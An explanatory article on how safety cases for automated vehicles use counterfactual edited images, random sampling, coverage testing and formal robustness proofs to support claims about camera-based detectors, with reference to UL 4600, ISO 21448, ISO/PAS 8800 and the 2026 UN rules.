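Before an automated car goes on sale, its manufacturer has to make a written argument, called a safety case, that the car is safe enough. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Edited photographs, simulations and track tests can all supply evidence, but someone has to state which claim each result supports and under what assumptions.

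### How a safety claim leads to test images

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, provide outline arguments for systems with machine-learned parts. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through one example, a camera-based detector of stop signs. The argument starts with the whole vehicle and ends with test images:

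1. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers use the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its worst-case braking to derive a requirement for the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and locate it to within 1.2 metres.
3. They translate this into a score they can compute on images. Mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and how well the detector's boxes fit, must be at least 0.90.
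4. The detector must reach that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.
5. The training data, a log of design decisions and a separate set of verification images provide the evidence.

Any of these steps can be wrong. In step 3, for example, someone has to show that 0.90 is strict enough to meet the requirement in step 2. The score is also an average, so a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss most of the few signs that stand in front of a red shopfront.

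This example already includes edited images. The photographs came from German roads, and too few showed heavy rain. The developers added synthetic samples, using a formula for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and inspected a random selection of them. The verification set also contains altered images of conditions that are hard to photograph. People outside the development team have to create that set, but they could still use the same image generator as the developers. The detector might then learn that generator's version of rain and pass the test even if it fails in real rain.

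### What the standards and rules require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. A broken camera falls under an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 provides a framework for the safety argument and guidance on design and testing. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision and has registered a project to replace it.

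ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in vehicles. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document gives principles for an argument specific to each project. ISO plans to revise this document too. On 7 October 2026, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, a project on general requirements within a new series that leaves room for later parts on machine learning.

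UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its most recent edition, the third, is from March 2023. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. One of the standard's main contributors explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that it requires no specific technology or design approach. The assessor has to be independent but can work for the developer. The developer does not have to publish the safety case, so a counterfactual image that reveals a weakness might never become public.

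The newest rules date from June 2026, when the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under one of them, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals. An official expects the version under that agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, to take effect in January 2027, but it will not bind countries that object or opt out (United Nations, 2026).

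Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January draft emphasized the safety case instead of setting a single performance threshold. In June, a proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An engineer who tests a perception model on edited images could usefully document the scope and limitations of the image editor as well.

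None of these official descriptions requires explanations of a model's outputs. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading for explainability, and the requirements that Hawkins quotes from the standard do not include explanations. The descriptions are much shorter than the full texts, so the full texts could still contain a clause on the subject.

Counterfactual images could help meet some of the requirements Hawkins quotes. Developers have to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", and a driving-action classifier that responds to coloured gleams on buildings has an unintended function. When designing tests, developers may use error guessing, in which engineers use their experience to guess where a system will fail. Counterfactual images can suggest such guesses. Developers also have to report conditions in which the AI system does not perform adequately.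 The vehicle's designers could then add another sensor or remove those conditions from the operational design domain.

### Finding a flip and failing to find one

Suppose an engineer edits a daytime photograph to look like night, and a pedestrian detector no longer finds the person in it. If the edit is valid and realistic and people can still see the pedestrian, this one image shows that the detector has a weakness. It doesn't matter how the engineer found the image or how many other attempts failed.

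If the search finds no such image, the detector may still have the weakness. The search tries only some of the changes that can occur on a road, and it is limited in several ways:

- The permitted edits can be too narrow, as in STEEX, which cannot move a car.
- The generator may not produce the relevant picture, as when one method mostly failed to add beards to women's faces.
- The optimizer may miss a flip that the generator could have produced.

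An engineer can plant faults in copies of a detector to estimate how strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that the real detector has no such fault. For example, the engineer could train copies to miss people in red coats at night, then run the same search on them. Suppose the engineer thinks, before the search, that there is a 10% chance the real detector has a fault of this kind. If the search finds 95% of the planted faults, finding nothing in the real detector lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the search finds only 30% of them, the chance is still about 7%. The estimate applies only to faults that are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

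### Four hundred night scenes without a flip

Testing a random sample of scenes gives a numerical limit on how common a weakness is. Suppose an engineer randomly selects 400 daytime photographs in which the detector finds a pedestrian, and edits them all to look like night. The detector still finds the pedestrian in all 400.

If the true flip rate is $p$ and the scenes are independent, the probability of seeing no flips in $n$ scenes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

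$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 400 scenes produces a flip, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true flip rate is about 0.75%. At any higher rate, the probability of seeing no flips in 400 scenes would be below 5%.

Suppose that 40 of the edits silently failed and left the picture in daylight. Those pictures could not reveal a weakness at night, so only 360 count. Similarity between scenes can reduce the count much further. If the 400 photographs came from 20 drives, and the scenes within each drive were so alike that the classifier's decision would flip for all of them or for none, the engineer would in effect have only 20 tests.

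| Contents of the 400 pictures | Independent, valid tests | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 unrelated scenes, all edits valid | 400 | 0.75% |
| 40 edits silently failed | 360 | 0.83% |
| 20 drives with 20 near-identical scenes each | 20 | 13.9% |

Even a bound of 0.75% may be too high for safety. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians at night could miss seven or eight of them at that rate. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the engineer would need 2,995 independent scenes without a flip.

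The bound applies only to scenes and edits sampled in the same way. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians on unlit roads and none on lit ones. If unlit roads make up 10% of the edited scenes, the flip rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 400 has a 13% chance of containing no flip. But if half of the pedestrians the car meets at night are on unlit roads, the detector will miss 2.5% of all the pedestrians it meets at night, which is more than three times the 0.75% bound that is correct for the edited scenes.

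An optimizer's success rate at finding counterfactuals cannot be used to estimate risk on the road. A search that can adjust street lamps, clothing and headlight glare until the detector misses the pedestrian might succeed in 90% of scenes. That figure measures how well the search works, but the lighting it finds could occur every night or once in ten years. To estimate the risk, an engineer would need to count how often such lighting appears in road recordings, then test the detector on a random sample of scenes with it. If 2% of night-time encounters with pedestrians have this lighting and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of those, misses in this lighting occur in 0.2% of night-time encounters.

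### From a daytime photograph to a pedestrian at night

Consider the claim "the detector will find this pedestrian at night". As evidence, an engineer has a daytime photograph of the pedestrian and an edited night version, and the detector finds the person in both. The claim follows only if all of these assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit kept the pedestrian's position, size and clothing. | People compare the two pictures without seeing the detector's output. |
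| The editing process did not make the pedestrian easier to detect, for example by sharpening the outline. | Run the editor with a request to change nothing and compare the detector's scores. |
| The picture resembles what this camera records at night, including sensor noise and motion blur. | Photograph similar scenes by day and night, and check that the real and edited changes have the same effect on the score. |
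| Other plausible versions of the night give the same result. | Vary the street lamps, headlights and reflections, and run the detector on each version. |
| Success in one frame carries over to the approach as a whole. | Run the detector on night recordings and check that it finds people early enough for the car to stop. |
| The car runs the same detector on images processed in the same way. | Process the pictures on the car's own computer and compare the outputs. |
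| The actual night falls within the tested conditions. | Compare road recordings with the list of tested conditions. |

If the engineer is 95% sure of each of the seven assumptions and the assumptions are independent, there is a 70% chance that all of them hold. Without independence, the chance could be as low as 65%.

The fourth assumption follows from the limits of causal counterfactuals. A daytime photograph does not determine how the same street would have looked at night, so one edited version can't establish it. The fifth is easy to overlook because a detector has many frames in which to detect a person as the car approaches. A dark coat stays dark from frame to frame, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. If the frames were independent, a detector that misses 5% of them would miss five in a row only about once in 3.2 million attempts.

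Where possible, engineers should photograph the scene at night with the car's own camera and the person in the same place, because this would make the first four assumptions unnecessary. Edited images are more useful for rare or dangerous scenes, such as a person lying on an unlit road, but edits of these scenes are also the hardest to compare with real photographs.

If the detector had missed the pedestrian in the edited picture, the engineer would need far less certainty to act on the result. A reasonable chance that the edit is realistic would be enough to justify a night-time track test.

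The claim also covers only the detector. In the system Hawkins describes, the detector's results go into a database of limited size, which has to merge and discard objects before the car decides what to do. A correct detection could be lost at that stage, and another sensor could make up for an object the detector missed.

### Coverage testing and robustness guarantees

Coverage testing starts from a list of conditions and checks that the test images include them. The list in Hawkins's example has four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. Spread evenly, the example's 52,000 photographs would provide about 30 images per combination, or less than one per combination for each of the 43 types of sign. Even if the classifier missed none of the 30 images for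 a combination, the upper bound on its miss rate there would still be 9.5% at 95% confidence.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of settings, such as dense fog with darkness, which takes far fewer images but can miss weaknesses that appear only when three conditions occur together. The verification set in Hawkins's example includes one such case, chosen with the help of experts, that combines fog, obscuration and low light.

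A counterfactual search can reveal conditions that coverage testing would miss because they are not on its list. For example, Jacob and colleagues' search revealed the gleams on buildings, which they had not listed in advance. An engineer could then add coloured reflections to the list and test them systematically at different sizes, positions and distances.

A formal robustness guarantee is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every image in a defined set. A simple model of haze, for example, mixes each pixel of the image $x$ with a uniform fog colour $c$:

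$$x_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,c,$$

where $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for complete fog. If the detector's score $s$ is linear, then

$$s(x_\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)\,s(x) + \varepsilon\,s(c).$$

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero. The clear photograph scores 4, an image of nothing but fog scores −6, and the score at haze level $\varepsilon$ is $4 - 10\varepsilon$, which is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.4. A counterfactual search could find a flip just above 0.4, while the proof rules out flips at every haze level below it, which no number of individual tests could do.

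For deep networks, a verification program typically calculates limits on the output of each layer in turn. If those limits are too loose, the program may be unable to prove that the classification cannot flip, even when it cannot. Hawkins cites results from DeepCert, a tool that combines tests with formal verification. In those results, the chosen stop-sign detector kept the required score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

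This kind of guarantee depends on the formula for haze. The formula above affects every pixel equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Each proof also covers only one photograph. Night is harder to express in a formula because lamps, shadows and reflections depend on the objects in the scene. A generator can produce images with these effects, but it doesn't provide a proof.

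| Method | What it can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | a weakness, possibly one that nobody had listed | all the changes it did not try |
| Random sample of edited scenes | an upper bound on the flip rate | scenes and edits sampled differently |
| Coverage testing | which listed conditions the tests included | conditions missing from the list |
| Formal guarantee | no flip anywhere in a defined set of images | all images outside that set |

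### After retraining

A counterfactual explanation describes one version of a model. The developers in Hawkins's example started with a network from an autonomous truck, trained many candidates and chose one. If an engineer had used a counterfactual image to find a weakness in the truck's network or in a rejected candidate, it would be worth checking the chosen detector for the same weakness, but the earlier image would not show that it was still there. The same is true each time the detector is retrained. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation and renewed approval, and another on regularly re-evaluating the safety argument.

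Counterfactual images found for an old detector are still useful after retraining because running the new detector on them takes little time. If the new detector fails on a valid image, it has the weakness too. If it passes, the fault may still be there, because many searches stop soon after crossing the old detector's decision boundary. Suppose the old detector stops detecting a pedestrian at a haze level of 0.41, and the new one stops detecting the same person at 0.43. An engineer who tested only the old image might conclude that retraining had removed the fault, although it had barely moved the boundary. The engineer therefore has to repeat the search on the new detector.

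The 400 night scenes also become less informative if developers keep retraining the detector until none of them flips. The 0.75% bound then no longer applies, because the developers have selected the detector for its success on those scenes. Similarly, developers who repair a classifier by retraining it on counterfactual images need different images to show that the repair worked.

### Can explanations justify confidence?

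Researchers who work on counterfactual explanations consider them useful for debugging and finding hazards, and the discovery of the gleams and the repair of classifiers with planted shortcuts give this view some support. The case for using explanations in assurance rests on a stronger claim, that knowledge of why a detector succeeds may apply to scenes nobody has tested. For example, if counterfactual images showed that a detector depends on seeing a person's legs, an engineer could predict that it would have trouble with people behind parked cars before any test included such a scene.

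Critics doubt that explanations made after training can support a safety case. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In her view, an explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. This objection applies most directly to simplified stand-in models, whereas the changed prediction for a counterfactual image comes from the original model. But if an engineer sees 20 such changes and concludes that the detector "uses the legs", that rule is also a simplified model and can be wrong in another scene.

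Explanations can also persuade people without giving them good reasons. A safety reviewer might feel reassured after seeing pictures in which the detector's output changes only when the pedestrian disappears, but those pictures would not show how many pedestrians the detector misses.

A counterfactual explanation that predicts a failure is useful even if it might be wrong, because an engineer can test the prediction and put the result in the safety case. When an explanation is used to predict success in untested scenes, the reviewer has to trust that the search for counterfactuals found everything that matters to the detector. Critics of this second use have the stronger argument, since current methods can't show that a search was complete.

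However, explanations can give developers reason to trust a good test result less. Suppose a stop-sign detector scores 0.92, but a valid edit to the trees behind a sign makes it miss the sign. If most stop signs in the verification images stand in front of trees, the score may overstate how well the detector works on city streets. The developers would need to test it on photographs of signs against other backgrounds before relying on it there.
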